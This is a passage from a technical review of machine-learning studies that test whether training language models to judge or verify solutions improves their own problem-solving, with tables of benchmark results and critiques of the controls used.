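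The second of those figures is more worrying, because solving training should raise solving scores a good deal and here 1,000 steps barely raised them. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen3-1.7B's AIME 2024 score from 11.9 to 35.6 in 500 steps. Qwen3 is a newer family and may respond better to training, so a Qwen2.5 model might never gain that much. Still, if the solving training here didn't work well, matching it is a weaker achievement.

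Scores for the untrained 3B and 7B models come only from other papers. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba's own description of these models, gives their scores on MATH. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) tested the 3B model on three contests, and the paper that reported the Qwen3 results above also tested the 7B model on AIME.

| Model and test | Untrained, from other papers | Solving-trained | Verdict-trained |
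|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH | 55.2 | 53.7 | 54.6 |
| 3B, MATH | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| 7B, MATH | 75.5 | 70.9 | 74.7 |
| 3B, AMC 2023 | 36.8 | 50.9 | 46.7 |
| 3B, AIME 2024 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| 3B, AIME 2025 | 2.1 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 9.4 | 16.3 | 19.4 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 7.7 | 18.1 | 11.7 |

On MATH, all six trained models score below the published figure for the untrained model. The models trained to give verdicts are within a point of it, and those trained to solve problems are 1.5 to 6.3 points below it. Taken at face value, these scores indicate that verdict training preserved the models' ability on MATH while solving training damaged it.

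But Alibaba reports scores on MATH, while the trained models were tested on MATH500, and the prompts, sampling and answer checking may also differ. For the 1.5B model, Alibaba reports 55.2, while the untrained score in the voting experiment was 52.2, even though voting normally raises accuracy. So Chen and colleagues' set-up seems to produce scores at least three points lower. If the same is true at the larger sizes, the untrained models would have scored at most about 63 and 72.5 in their tests. Verdict training would then have raised scores by two or three points, and solving training would still have lowered them by about as much.

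Even this correction depends on which score is used for the untrained model. Chen, Ma and colleagues measured 78.6 on MATH500 for the untrained 7B model, using the same sampling settings as the self-verification study. With that baseline, subtracting three points leaves 75.6, which makes the verdict-trained model's 74.7 a small loss.

The contest results look more favorable to transfer, since both kinds of training beat the untrained scores on all five rows, often by a wide margin. I trust these comparisons more than the ones on MATH because AIME answers are whole numbers, which leaves little room for one paper's answer checker to be stricter than another's.

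 The CompassJudger-2 tests also put the untrained 7B model at 6.7 on AIME 2025, close to the 7.7 in the table.

On the two AIMEs combined, the 7B model went from 8.5% to 15.5% with verdict training and to 17.2% with solving training, so verdict training achieved about four fifths of the gain from solving training. For the 3B model on AMC, it achieved about 70%. The absolute gains are small, since seven points over 60 problems is about four more problems solved on average. The 2024 problems may also have been in Qwen2.5's pre-training data.

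Almost any reinforcement learning might raise scores somewhat. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* trained the same 3B model on logic puzzles that contained none of the test problems, and its AMC score rose from 36.8 to 38.8. This two-point gain is far smaller than the ten-point gain in the table, but the puzzle training lasted only 59 updates.

Verdict training thus probably improved the models' ability to solve contest problems. On MATH, it may have done little more than preserve what the models could already do, and its lead there is largely due to a poor control. Running the untrained 3B and 7B models through the same six tests would remove most of this guesswork and take very little compute compared with the training.

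### Does learning to solve also teach judging?

Chen and colleagues report an asymmetry in which learning to verify improves solving, but learning to solve doesn't improve verifying. To test the second claim, they had each model judge solutions written by a different model, the 7B Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The figures are the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Starting model | Untrained | Solving-trained | Verdict-trained |
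|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The asymmetry is clear at 1.5B, where verdict training added 16.7 points and solving training added 0.4. At 3B, solving training made the model a worse judge, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that rewarding only solutions lowered a 7B judge's accuracy. But at 7B, verdict training added 5.0 points and solving training added 4.4, so the asymmetry nearly disappeared. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no sign that the asymmetry would hold for larger models.

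At 1.5B, training on solving hardly improved solving, so the model gained little new ability that could carry over to judging. A fair test of whether solving skill carries over would need a control that had clearly become better at solving.

The 1.5B model's judging score rose from 45.6 to 62.3, but part of the gain may come from learning to give a valid verdict every time, because the untrained score is below what a coin toss would earn. Whether 62.3 is a good score depends on the share of correct solutions in the test, since a judge that always says "correct" scores exactly that share.

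A second voting experiment suggests that the judgments did become useful. Chen and colleagues had each 1.5B model judge its own 32 answers and combined those verdicts with the vote. This raised the verdict-trained model's average score over the four tests by 1.5 points. The untrained and solving-trained models each lost almost a point, mostly on Minerva. On MATH500, the verdict-trained model rose from 55.2 to 56.4, while the solving-trained model fell from 54.2 to 53.0.

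The most informative experiment tested whether the models notice errors while solving. The researchers collected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions to 1,545 problems from the benchmarks, and GPT-4.1 rewrote them as unfinished solutions of varying length with mistakes inserted. Each model then had to continue from the faulty beginning, and succeeded if it still reached the correct answer. The model trained to give verdicts did much better than the other two, while the model trained to solve problems did only marginally better than the untrained one.

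This result includes the starting model, so it doesn't depend on the quality of the control. It also suggests that transfer could work because a model that has learned to check finished solutions for errors might also check its own half-finished ones and go back to fix them. But deliberately planted mistakes are probably easier to notice than a model's own, and ordinary problems don't begin with someone else's error. A model could therefore improve a lot on this test and only a little at ordinary solving, which is roughly the pattern in the MATH500 scores.

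The 1.5B results are encouraging for an overseer, because judging improved by 16.7 points while solving improved by at most two or three points on any large test. The 7B results are less encouraging, since judging improved by only 5.0 points and the AIME scores rose by seven, if the outside baselines are right.

### Combining the two rewards

If verdict training and solving training teach partly different things, a model might benefit from both. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of combining them, each lasting 1,000 steps. The mixed schedule rewards both solutions and verdicts in every step, a method they took from *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*. The staged schedule trains on verdicts for 400 steps and then on solutions for 600, the same order as JudgeRLVR. The alternating schedule trains on solutions for a number of steps, then on verdicts about the solutions the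 model has just produced, and repeats.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Verdicts only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Mixed | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Staged | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

The alternating schedule beat solving training at all three sizes, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. The researchers compare the combined schedules only with solving training, and the schedules compare well with it except for the mixed and staged ones at 7B. But at 3B, no combination did better than training on verdicts alone, and at 1.5B, replacing the last 600 steps of verdict training with solving training did not improve results.

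At 7B, alternating between the two kinds of training seems to have combined their strengths. It recovered nearly all of the control's advantage on AIME 2025 (17.7 against 18.1) and scored 68.0 on AMC, higher than either kind alone. On MATH500 it scored 72.9, which is between the two and below every published score for the untrained model. The average gain was only 1.4 points, which a second training run could reverse.

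The mixed schedule's poor result at 7B is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues argue that the solving objective dominates when a training step uses both rewards. But if anything, the verdict reward seems to have dominated here, since the mixed model's scores (59.2 on AMC, 73.5 on MATH500 and 9.8 on AIME 2025) resemble the verdict-only model's more than the control's.

The researchers acknowledge that they chose these schedules by hand, that verification requires extra compute, and that they tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters, and only on mathematics.

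### VeriThinker: learning the verdict by imitation

VeriThinker appeared nine months before the self-verification study and, unlike that study, includes the starting model in every comparison. It also replaces the written judgment with one of two fixed sentences, stating either that every step is correct or that there may be mistakes. Chen, Ma and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train models to give these verdicts on about 340,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. Only the words of the verdict counted towards the training loss, so the models weren't learning to imitate the solutions they read.

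The purpose was to stop reasoning models from repeatedly checking correct work. The argument is that a model that can tell a step is right has less reason to write "Wait" and start again. The table shows average reasoning length and average accuracy on MATH500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Starting model | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 62.3 → 64.0 | 10,407 → 7,264 |
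| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 71.2 → 74.3 | 9,554 → 6,327 |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | 55.1 → 55.5 | 10,928 → 8,265 |

The models' reasoning became about a quarter to a third shorter, and their accuracy rose slightly. Nearly all of the gain came from AIME. On MATH500, the 7B Qwen model gained 0.8 points, while the 14B Qwen model lost 0.2 and the Llama model lost 0.7. If some of the original models' longest attempts hit a length limit, shorter reasoning could also raise AIME scores without any improvement in mathematical skill.

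That problem doesn't arise with models that don't reason at length. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 78.6 to 80.2 and two Qwen2.5-Math models gained 2.6 and 3.2 points, while the length of their solutions changed little. These gains of 8 to 16 problems are about the size of the 1.5B model's gain from verdict rewards. The gains of these three models can't come from practice at writing solutions, because they wrote none during training.

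Chen, Ma and colleagues also varied the responses that the 7B reasoning model was trained to give. Swapping the two sentences, so that it approved wrong solutions and rejected correct ones, shortened its reasoning about as much as the proper labels did and kept its accuracy. Replacing the sentences with "North" and "South" had the same effect. Random labels didn't shorten the reasoning, so fine-tuning on short responses wasn't enough by itself. The model apparently benefited from learning to tell correct and incorrect solutions apart, whatever it had to call them.

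To look for the mechanism, the researchers took 50 correct solutions to MATH500 problems and cut each one off just before the model first wrote "Wait". After verdict training, the model was much less likely to write "Wait" next. When the researchers planted an error, such as changing 3 × 7 = 21 to 27, the probability of "Wait" was about one point higher than in the original model. A model fine-tuned on short solutions became less likely to write "Wait" with or without the error, and its average accuracy on the three tests fell by 4.8 points. These results fit the corrupted-solution test in the later study, although a one-point change is weak evidence of better error detection.

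The three trained reasoning models judged GSM8K solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct correctly about 94 to 96% of the time. Because Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solves 95.6% of GSM8K problems, a judge that approved every solution would have done about as well. On MATH500, where it solves 85.0%, the trained models were right 87 to 91% of the time, a modest improvement over approving everything.

VeriThinker did not include a control model rewarded for correct answers on the same problems, so it can't show how training on verdicts compares with training on solving. Its results make it more plausible that training on verdicts alone can slightly improve solving, including in models larger than 7B.

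### A larger model, on programming

ByteDance's experiment with Seed-OSS-36B is the closest to a large-scale replication. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained this non-Qwen model on competitive programming problems instead of mathematics. In one version, they first trained it with reinforcement learning to judge programs. The model read a problem and a program, traced the program's execution, tried edge cases and decided whether the program was correct. They rewarded only the verdict, using labels from running about 160,000 programs against tests.

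By step 420, about 89% of the model's verdicts were correct. It accepted about 96% of correct programs from the start, so training mainly taught it to reject incorrect ones. The share of accepted programs that were correct rose from about 78% to 89%.

The researchers then trained this judge to solve problems and compared it with a model trained to solve problems without first learning to judge. On AetherCode, a set of 456 contest problems, the model with judge training reached about 38%, with solutions of similar length to the other model's. The other model levelled off at about 33%, or about 23 fewer problems. Because it had stopped improving, training it for longer probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

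However, judge training wasn't the only difference between the two. Before the verdict rewards began, the judge was trained to imitate about 2,000 written judgments from a checkpoint that had already been through solving training. The programs it judged also came from earlier solving runs. Some of what the models learned in solving training could have reached the judge through this material. A control given the same programs and trained to imitate the same judgments, but with uninformative verdict rewards, would show how much.

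The 38% was also measured after both kinds of training. It suggests that learning to judge code prepared the model to learn more from training on solving, which is different from making it better at solving straight away. *V1* (2026) reports that training a model to solve coding problems and compare pairs of its own solutions at the same time led to higher first-attempt accuracy than training it only to solve them. Both models were rewarded for writing correct programs, so neither result shows how well a model trained only to judge code would write it.

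## A preference judge tested as a solver: the vision-language evidence

The self-verification study and VeriThinker trained models to check mathematical solutions. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, only to say which of two answers was better, as J1 and RM-R1 do. The model's average score on 22 problem-solving tests rose by about three points. The same training raised the scores of four other starting models by about one point each.

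### Preference judging and correctness checking

A correctness label records whether an answer is right, while a preference label records which of two answers a person or a model liked better, and both may be right or both wrong. Suppose two captions describe a photo of a dog beside a bicycle, and one mentions a helmet that isn't there. Annotators will probably prefer the other caption, but they might also prefer a caption because it is more detailed or better written. Because there is often no single right answer to work out, judging preferences gives less practice at solving problems than checking a numerical answer does, which makes any transfer from preference judging to solving more surprising.

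Like J1 and RM-R1, LLaVA-Critic-R1 compares fixed pairs of other models' answers, whereas the self-verification models judged their own latest answers one at a time. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes pairwise comparison, sometimes with ties allowed, as the usual way to train text judges. LLaVA-Critic-R1 mainly adds images to this design. Its data also differ from J1's, since its pairs come from captioning and answering questions about natural images, while the worse answers in J1's 5,000 MATH pairs are simply wrong.

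### Turning preferences into a checkable task

The training data were about 40,000 response pairs collected for LLaVA-Critic, an earlier judge trained with SFT. Each pair came with an image, a question, a label from human or GPT annotators, and a long GPT-written explanation organised around five fixed criteria. Wang and colleagues deleted the explanations and criteria so that the judge would find its own way to compare answers instead of copying GPT's. They prompted the judge only for the number of the better response, or a set sentence if the two were equally good, and used a rule to compare its output with the label. The labels still carry some of GPT's knowledge, because GPT's preferences depend partly on what it saw in the images.

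The reward has two parts:

r = 0.9 × r_preference + 0.1 × r_format

The first part of the reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label. The second is 1 if the model puts its reasoning between special markers and its final answer in a box. Training used GRPO, without an imitation stage.

The format term can matter more than its weight of 0.1 suggests, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. If all eight judgments of a pair reach the wrong verdict and one of them also breaks the format, the rewards are seven 0.1s and one 0. The advantages are then +0.38 and −2.65, the same as if the seven rewards had been 1. Once every output follows the format, the term adds 0.1 to every reward and the normalisation cancels it.

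### Scores before and after

The abstract reports an average relative gain of 5.7% across 26 benchmarks, or 3.1 points. The average leaves out the two agent benchmarks and includes two judging benchmarks. The table below gives separate averages for solving and judging, calculated from the published scores. The starting model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and "format only" is a control run that rewarded the format but not the verdict.

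| Tests | Untrained, answering directly | Untrained, told to reason first | Format only | LLaVA-Critic-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and general questions (7) | 58.6 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 60.7 |
| Mathematics with images (3) | 44.8 | 47.0 | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 50.6 | 53.8 | 54.7 | 55.2 |
| Other image reasoning (5) | 38.7 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 40.5 |
| Charts and diagrams (4) | 73.3 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 74.5 |
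| Video (2) | 46.3 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 53.2 |
| All 22 solving tests | 53.4 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 56.4 |
| Judging (2) | 61.3 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 68.1 |

Most of the gains that Wang and colleagues report compare the trained model, which reasoned before answering, with the untrained model answering directly. When both models are prompted to reason, the gain is 2.7 points instead of 3.0. Of the 22 scores, 21 rose, and only the score on Blind, a test of simple visual judgments, fell, by about a point or half a point depending on the baseline. The largest gain was on MathVision, a set of competition problems with diagrams, where the trained model scored 30.6, compared with 22.1 for the untrained model answering directly and 24.3 with the reasoning prompt.

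The agent results are much weaker evidence. On OSWorld, where a model operates a computer through its graphical interface, the score rose from 2.7 to 3.5, or about three more tasks out of 369. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, it rose from 14.0 to 16.3, or about seven more tasks out of 300.

Wang and colleagues repeated the training with four other starting models. ThinkLite-VL-7B is Qwen2.5-VL-7B after reinforcement learning to solve problems, and the two MiMo-VL models already reasoned well before judge training.

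| Starting model | Solving average | Judging average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.4 → 56.4 | 61.3 → 68.1 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | 56.7 → 57.5 | 57.2 → 64.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-SFT | 62.7 → 63.6 | 66.2 → 72.5 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 64.3 → 65.4 | 64.8 → 72.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision (20 solving tests) | 47.2 → 48.4 | not reported |

Solving improved every time, which is hard to attribute to chance. But the three models that could already reason gained only about a point in solving, while their judging improved by six to eight points. The paper's record for models of this size, 71.9 on MMMU, was set by a judge built on MiMo-VL-7B-RL, which scored 70.3 before judge training. More than half of Llama's average gain came from two tests, MathVision and MMMU.

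These models also had more losses. On EMMA, which has mathematics, science and coding problems with images, the ThinkLite judge lost 1.3 points and the MiMo judges lost 2.0 and 0.5. The ThinkLite judge also lost 1.6 points on V*, a test of finding small details in large images. Its MathVision score is 34.2 in one of the paper's tables and 32.4 in two others, so it is unclear whether it gained or lost relative to ThinkLite itself, which scored 32.9.

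### How much comes from the format

The format-only run used the same 40,000 pairs, with a reward weight of 1 for the format and 0 for the verdict. Over the 22 solving tests, telling the untrained model to reason first added 0.3 points, rewarding the format added another 0.3, and rewarding verdicts as well added 2.4.

The shares vary widely by subject. On MMMU, the prompt and the format reward account for 4.1 of the 4.6 points gained, so the preference labels added only 0.5 points on the test that depends most on academic knowledge. In mathematics they account for nearly half of the gain. On perception, reasoning before answering made the untrained model slightly worse, and only the run with verdict rewards beat the model that answered directly.

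Wang and colleagues conclude that judge training taught the model to follow the think-then-answer format and to see better. To choose between two descriptions of an image, a judge has to look for details that one of them invented, and the same skill helps when it answers questions itself. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by some of the same researchers, gives this explanation modest support. It has judges compare answers on one criterion at a time. On how well an answer uses the image, LLaVA-Critic-R1 beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 57.6 to 51.7 on open-ended requests and by 53.1 to 46.9 on reasoning problems. Averaged over all five criteria for reasoning problems, it did slightly worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 53.2 against 55.3. These scores are all close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the image-use gain on reasoning problems is only about five judgments out of 81.

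The format-only run is also a weaker control than training with random labels would be, because learning stops once every output follows the format. Some of the 2.4 points could therefore come from reinforcement learning in general.

Another ablation restored the GPT explanations and used SFT to train the model to imitate them. On the same 40,000 pairs, this model averaged 52.8 at solving and 62.0 at judging, close to the untrained model's 53.4 and 61.3. Its solving scores fell only on perception and charts and rose slightly on image reasoning and video, although Wang and colleagues say that SFT substantially damages solving. Reinforcement learning on the same pairs, with less information about each, scored 56.4 at solving and 68.1 at judging. This suggests that the results for RISE-Judge and CompassJudger, which were trained mostly to imitate written judgments, may understate what judge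 training can do.

Wang and colleagues also plotted judging and solving ability during training. Both rose for about 200 steps. Judging then began to fluctuate, while solving peaked near step 350 and started to decline. The shared rise doesn't show that one ability caused the other, and the late decline suggests that solving wouldn't have kept improving with more judge training.

### Judge training against solving training

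ThinkLite-VL-7B started from the same model as LLaVA-Critic-R1 but was trained to solve problems rather than judge answers. It averaged 56.7 on the 22 solving tests, against 56.4 for LLaVA-Critic-R1. It was two points better at mathematics with images and slightly better on charts, but worse on video and perception. So judge training came very close to solving training, as it did in the self-verification study. ThinkLite isn't a proper control, though, because it was trained on 70,000 different problems, including mathematics and charts. Those problems may have been less useful for some of these tests.

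Training the model to solve problems made it a worse judge. ThinkLite averaged 57.2 on judging, down from 61.3 for the untrained model. Three other models trained on solving from the same base also judged worse than the base model. One of them, Vision-R1-7B, was right only 32.3% of the time, far below chance, so it probably often failed to give a usable verdict. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that rewarding only solutions made a text judge worse.

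The researchers then combined the two kinds of data in three ways:

| Training | Solving average | Judging average |
|---|---|---|
| Judging only | 56.4 | 68.1 |
| Solving only | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| Mixed together | 55.5 | 64.9 |
| Judging, then solving | 56.5 | 62.9 |
| Solving, then judging | 57.5 | 64.9 |

Training on solving first and judging last produced the best solver, but it beat training on solving alone by 0.8 points and used 110,000 examples instead of 70,000. The run that mixed the two tasks used just as much data and produced a worse solver than training on either task alone.

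### Choosing among its own answers

Wang and colleagues also used LLaVA-Critic-R1 to judge its own answers at test time. It answered each question 128 times, then compared the answers in pairs and kept the winners until one was left, which takes 127 comparisons. Averaged over five benchmarks, a single answer scored 54.9, and the most common of the 128 answers scored 58.3. The answer chosen by the untrained Qwen model scored 59.4, and the one chosen by LLaVA-Critic-R1 scored 64.0.

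The trained judge therefore scored 4.6 points higher than the untrained one when choosing among the same answers. That gain is in the whole system's performance, not the model's own solving, and it requires about 250 outputs per question. The 13.8% improvement in the abstract is again relative, and it averages this model with the one built on ThinkLite. Their gains were 9.1 and 6.4 points, respectively. The ThinkLite version was the better solver but the weaker judge, and its final score was slightly lower, at 63.5.

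A perfect judge, which always picked a correct answer when there was one, would have scored 93.9. That figure overstates how much better a judge could do, because many of the questions are multiple-choice, and 128 guesses among four options will almost certainly include the right one.

### Why the result may not carry over to text

All 26 benchmarks use images, video or screenshots, so they don't measure whether LLaVA-Critic-R1 became better at text problems. If much of its gain came from seeing more accurately, that part would not carry over to a text judge. The improvement in reasoning is more likely to carry over. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with images also improved reasoning on text. *Magistral* (2025), which describes Mistral's reasoning models, reports that training only on text raised the score on MMMU, an image benchmark, by 5 points to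 70%. Both papers trained models to solve problems, however, so they show that reasoning gains can transfer between text and images but don't test whether training a model to judge produces those gains.

In *SPARK*, Liu, Zang and colleagues (2025) ran judge training on both kinds of model. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who studied reasoning judges in post-training.) Their method rewards solving and judging together, but their baselines include a "Reward-Only" run that trained only judging and a "Policy-Only" run that trained only solving.

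| Starting model | Measure | Untrained | Solving only | Judging only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | solving (7 tests) | 49.1 | 55.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | judging | 42.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (text) | solving (6 tests) | 51.2 | 51.8 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (text) | judging | 45.3 | 44.4 | 42.0 |

With images, judge training produced three quarters of the gain that solving training did, which supports LLaVA-Critic-R1's result on the same starting model. With text, it added only 0.4 points. GSM8K fell by 1.7 and MATH500 by 2.6, while the science and mathematics part of MMLU rose by 3.5. The text results are only weak evidence that transfer needs images, because judge training on text didn't improve judging, and solving training hardly improved solving either. SPARK's judging data also label answers by correctness, so these runs are presumably closer to self-verification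 than to preference judging.

The text experiment in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) is more favourable. Rewarding a model only for its critiques significantly improved its mathematics, though far less than rewarding solutions did. The critique rewards also depended on correctness, and the model had first imitated 1,339 critiques by GPT-5, which may have taught it some mathematics.

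The nearest text counterpart to LLaVA-Critic-R1 is RM-R1, whose problem-solving ability barely changed in Sun and colleagues' tests. But the RM-R1 models they tested already reasoned at length before judge training, so they had little to gain from learning to think before answering. ThinkLite and MiMo also reasoned at length before judge training, and they gained only about a point, even with images. A fairer comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-7B would be an ordinary instruction-following model trained by reinforcement learning on text pairs, with no imitation stage. Testing J1's 8B judge on ordinary benchmarks would provide that comparison.

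## Training on judging before or alongside solving

Developers rarely want a model that can only judge, so several groups have trained one model to both solve problems and judge solutions. They usually compare it with a model trained only to solve, and the model trained on both often solves more problems. This comparison doesn't show whether learning to judge improves solving by itself, because it might only help a model that is also learning to solve. Finding out requires comparing four models: the starting model, one trained only to solve, one trained only to judge, and one trained on both.

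Two studies report all four. *JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics, and *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained one on programming. The table gives average solving scores.

| Tests | Starting model | Solving only | Judging only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeRLVR, five mathematics tests | 74.0 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 79.8 |
| JudgeRLVR, five other tests | 74.5 | 73.7 | 77.8 | 78.1 |
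| Critique-Coder 4B, five coding scores | 44.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 | 47.2 |

Adding judging to training on solving raised all three averages, by 3.7, 4.4 and 1.5 points. Training on judging alone raised the first two but left the programming model slightly worse than before.

### JudgeRLVR: judging first, then solving

Duo and colleagues, from Peking University and Xiaomi, first fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B on public examples of long reasoning. The resulting model, which is the starting point for all their comparisons, was already strong, scoring 97.4% on MATH500 and 85.7% on AIME 2024.

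The training set was 113,000 mathematics problems with known answers. To produce solutions for the judging stage, the starting model and Xiaomi's smaller MiMo-7B-RL each attempted every problem eight times. The judge saw only the short solution each model wrote up after its reasoning, because the researchers expected the full reasoning to distract it. They favoured problems that the two models solved only some of the time, and kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to each. The judge wrote an analysis and a verdict, and earned a reward if the verdict matched the solution's label.

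After 145 steps of training on judging, the researchers rewarded the same model for correct answers for another 105 steps. They rewarded the solving-trained control for correct answers for all 250 steps. In other runs, they either stopped after the judging stage or replaced that stage with an equal mix of judging and solving.

| Test | Starting model | Solving only | Judging only | Judging, then solving | Mixed, then solving |
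|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 85.7 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 74.1 | 77.0 | 76.3 | 78.7 | 79.7 |
| MATH500 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| HMMT 2025 (university-run contest) | 57.1 | 60.8 | 61.5 | 70.0 | 69.0 |
| BeyondAIME (harder contest problems) | 55.5 | 58.3 | 57.3 | 63.9 | 63.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 63.0 | 61.2 | 66.9 | 66.4 | 63.7 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 86.8 | 85.4 | 87.4 | 87.0 | 87.1 |
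| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 57.4 | 58.2 | 61.4 | 63.9 | 56.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 80.6 | 79.9 | 85.9 | 86.4 | 80.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 84.6 | 83.6 | 87.3 | 86.8 | 87.4 |
| Average tokens, mathematics | 22,600 | 23,400 | 22,400 | 14,800 | 16,400 |
| Average tokens, other tests | 9,100 | 9,800 | 8,500 | 9,100 | 12,400 |

Training on judging and then solving beat training on solving alone on nine of the ten tests. On MATH500, it scored 0.8 points lower, a difference of four problems. The largest gain was 9.2 points on HMMT, or about three more problems out of 30. Duo and colleagues also report that solutions to mathematics problems became 42% shorter, which is the mean of five percentage changes, including a 71% reduction on MATH500. The average number of tokens fell by 37%.

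### What the judging stage did by itself

Duo and colleagues conclude that better judging doesn't reliably make a model better at solving, based on comparing the judging-only model with the one that went on to the solving stage. But compared with the starting model, the judging-only model improved on nine of ten tests and lost 0.2 points on the other. Its mathematics average rose by 1.9 points, almost as much as the 2.1 points from 250 steps of solving training. On the other five tests it gained 3.3 points, while the model trained on solving lost 0.8.

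This is the broadest evidence so far of transfer from judging in a text model. The judge trained only on mathematics, yet its LiveCodeBench score rose by four points, and exposure to mathematics problems is unlikely to explain that gain. It also gained 3.9 points on GPQA Diamond, or about eight of 198 questions. But one of its largest gains was on IFEval, which suggests that some of the improvement came from following instructions more closely. The judging prompt asked for a concise analysis and a box containing only the verdict, so the training rewarded obeying a format. These are also single training runs, so a repeat might give somewhat different scores.

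The solving stage then added 3.9 points in mathematics and only 0.3 elsewhere, so most of the gain in mathematics came from this stage, while most of the gain elsewhere came from judging. Solving training was also more productive after judging, adding the 3.9 points in 105 steps, compared with 2.1 points in 250 steps from the starting model. Chen and colleagues' self-verification study used the same order in its staged schedule and gained at most 1.4 points over solving training.

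For oversight, this means a judge's test scores may understate what someone could do with its weights. Duo and colleagues' judge scored about two points higher in mathematics than its starting model, but after a short period of ordinary solving training, it scored almost six points higher than the starting model.

The mixed run weakens the claim that judging has to come first. It scored 79.7 in mathematics, practically the same as the 79.8 from judging first. It did worse only outside mathematics, by 3.1 points, with losses of 7.5 on LiveCodeBench and 6.0 on IFEval. Duo and colleagues attribute this to interference between the two objectives. Training on mathematics answers may also slowly erode other abilities, and the mixed run included more of it. The solving-only model had the most solving training and the lowest average outside mathematics, while the two models with 105 steps of it or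 none had the highest. If so, judging helped partly because it replaced training that did harm.

### Whether the total training was equal

The two main runs had the same number of steps, each with a batch of 256 and eight outputs per prompt, but their total computation differed. Preparing the judging data took 16 attempts at each of 113,000 problems, or about 1.8 million solutions. The solving-only run trained on about 512,000 solutions (250 steps × 256 prompts × 8 outputs). Generating a solution takes less computation than generating it and then training on it, but the solving-only run had no equivalent of this preparation.

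The training may have favoured the control, because JudgeRLVR may have trained on fewer tokens. Judgments of short write-ups are probably shorter than solutions to contest problems, and the solutions also became shorter in the second stage. Duo and colleagues don't report token totals for either run, so it's unclear which used more computation overall.

The judge also read many correct solutions. Half of the attempts it read came from MiMo-7B-RL, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The control learned only from its own attempts. Showing the control the same solutions without asking for a verdict would have tested whether reading them helped.

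Length limits may matter too, as in the self-verification study. All the models had a limit of 65,536 tokens. The solving-only model averaged 34,300 on BeyondAIME, so some of its attempts probably hit the limit. JudgeRLVR averaged 21,300, so it probably lost fewer points this way.

### Perplexity and backtracking words

Duo and colleagues believe that a model trained to judge learns to reject bad approaches before writing them out. In one of their examples, two models convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, and both answer (3, π/2). The model trained only to solve first considers negative radii, other angles and whether to use degrees, while JudgeRLVR, which was also trained to judge, finishes in a few lines.

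They tested the idea with two measurements. The first is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the tokens of a text probabilities p₁ to p_T, then

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T )

A text has a perplexity of 2 if each of its tokens had a probability of one half, and 4 if each had a probability of one quarter. The researchers sampled ten outputs at each training step and measured their perplexity under the starting model. Perplexity stayed roughly flat during solving-only training and rose during the judging stage. They interpret this as a change of style that carries over to solving.

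The rise shows that the model's outputs moved away from what the starting model would have written, but it doesn't show that they improved. The model was writing judgments during the judging stage, and if those were the outputs sampled, the measurement doesn't cover its solutions.

For the second measurement, the researchers counted 14 words that often mark a change of direction, including "but", "however", "actually" and "wait", in 1,000 outputs at each step of the solving stage. Both the number of these words and their frequency fell substantially. The frequency is more informative, because shorter outputs have fewer words of every kind. But the researchers report these counts only for JudgeRLVR, not for the solving-only run, and some of the words, such as "while" and "still", have many other uses.

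The output lengths are a better test of the explanation, and they support only part of it. After the judging stage alone, solutions to mathematics problems averaged 22,400 tokens, almost the same as the starting model's 22,600. The reduction came later, when the judge went back to solving, whereas VeriThinker's reasoning models wrote less as soon as they had learned to give verdicts.

### URPO: ranking answers in the same batch

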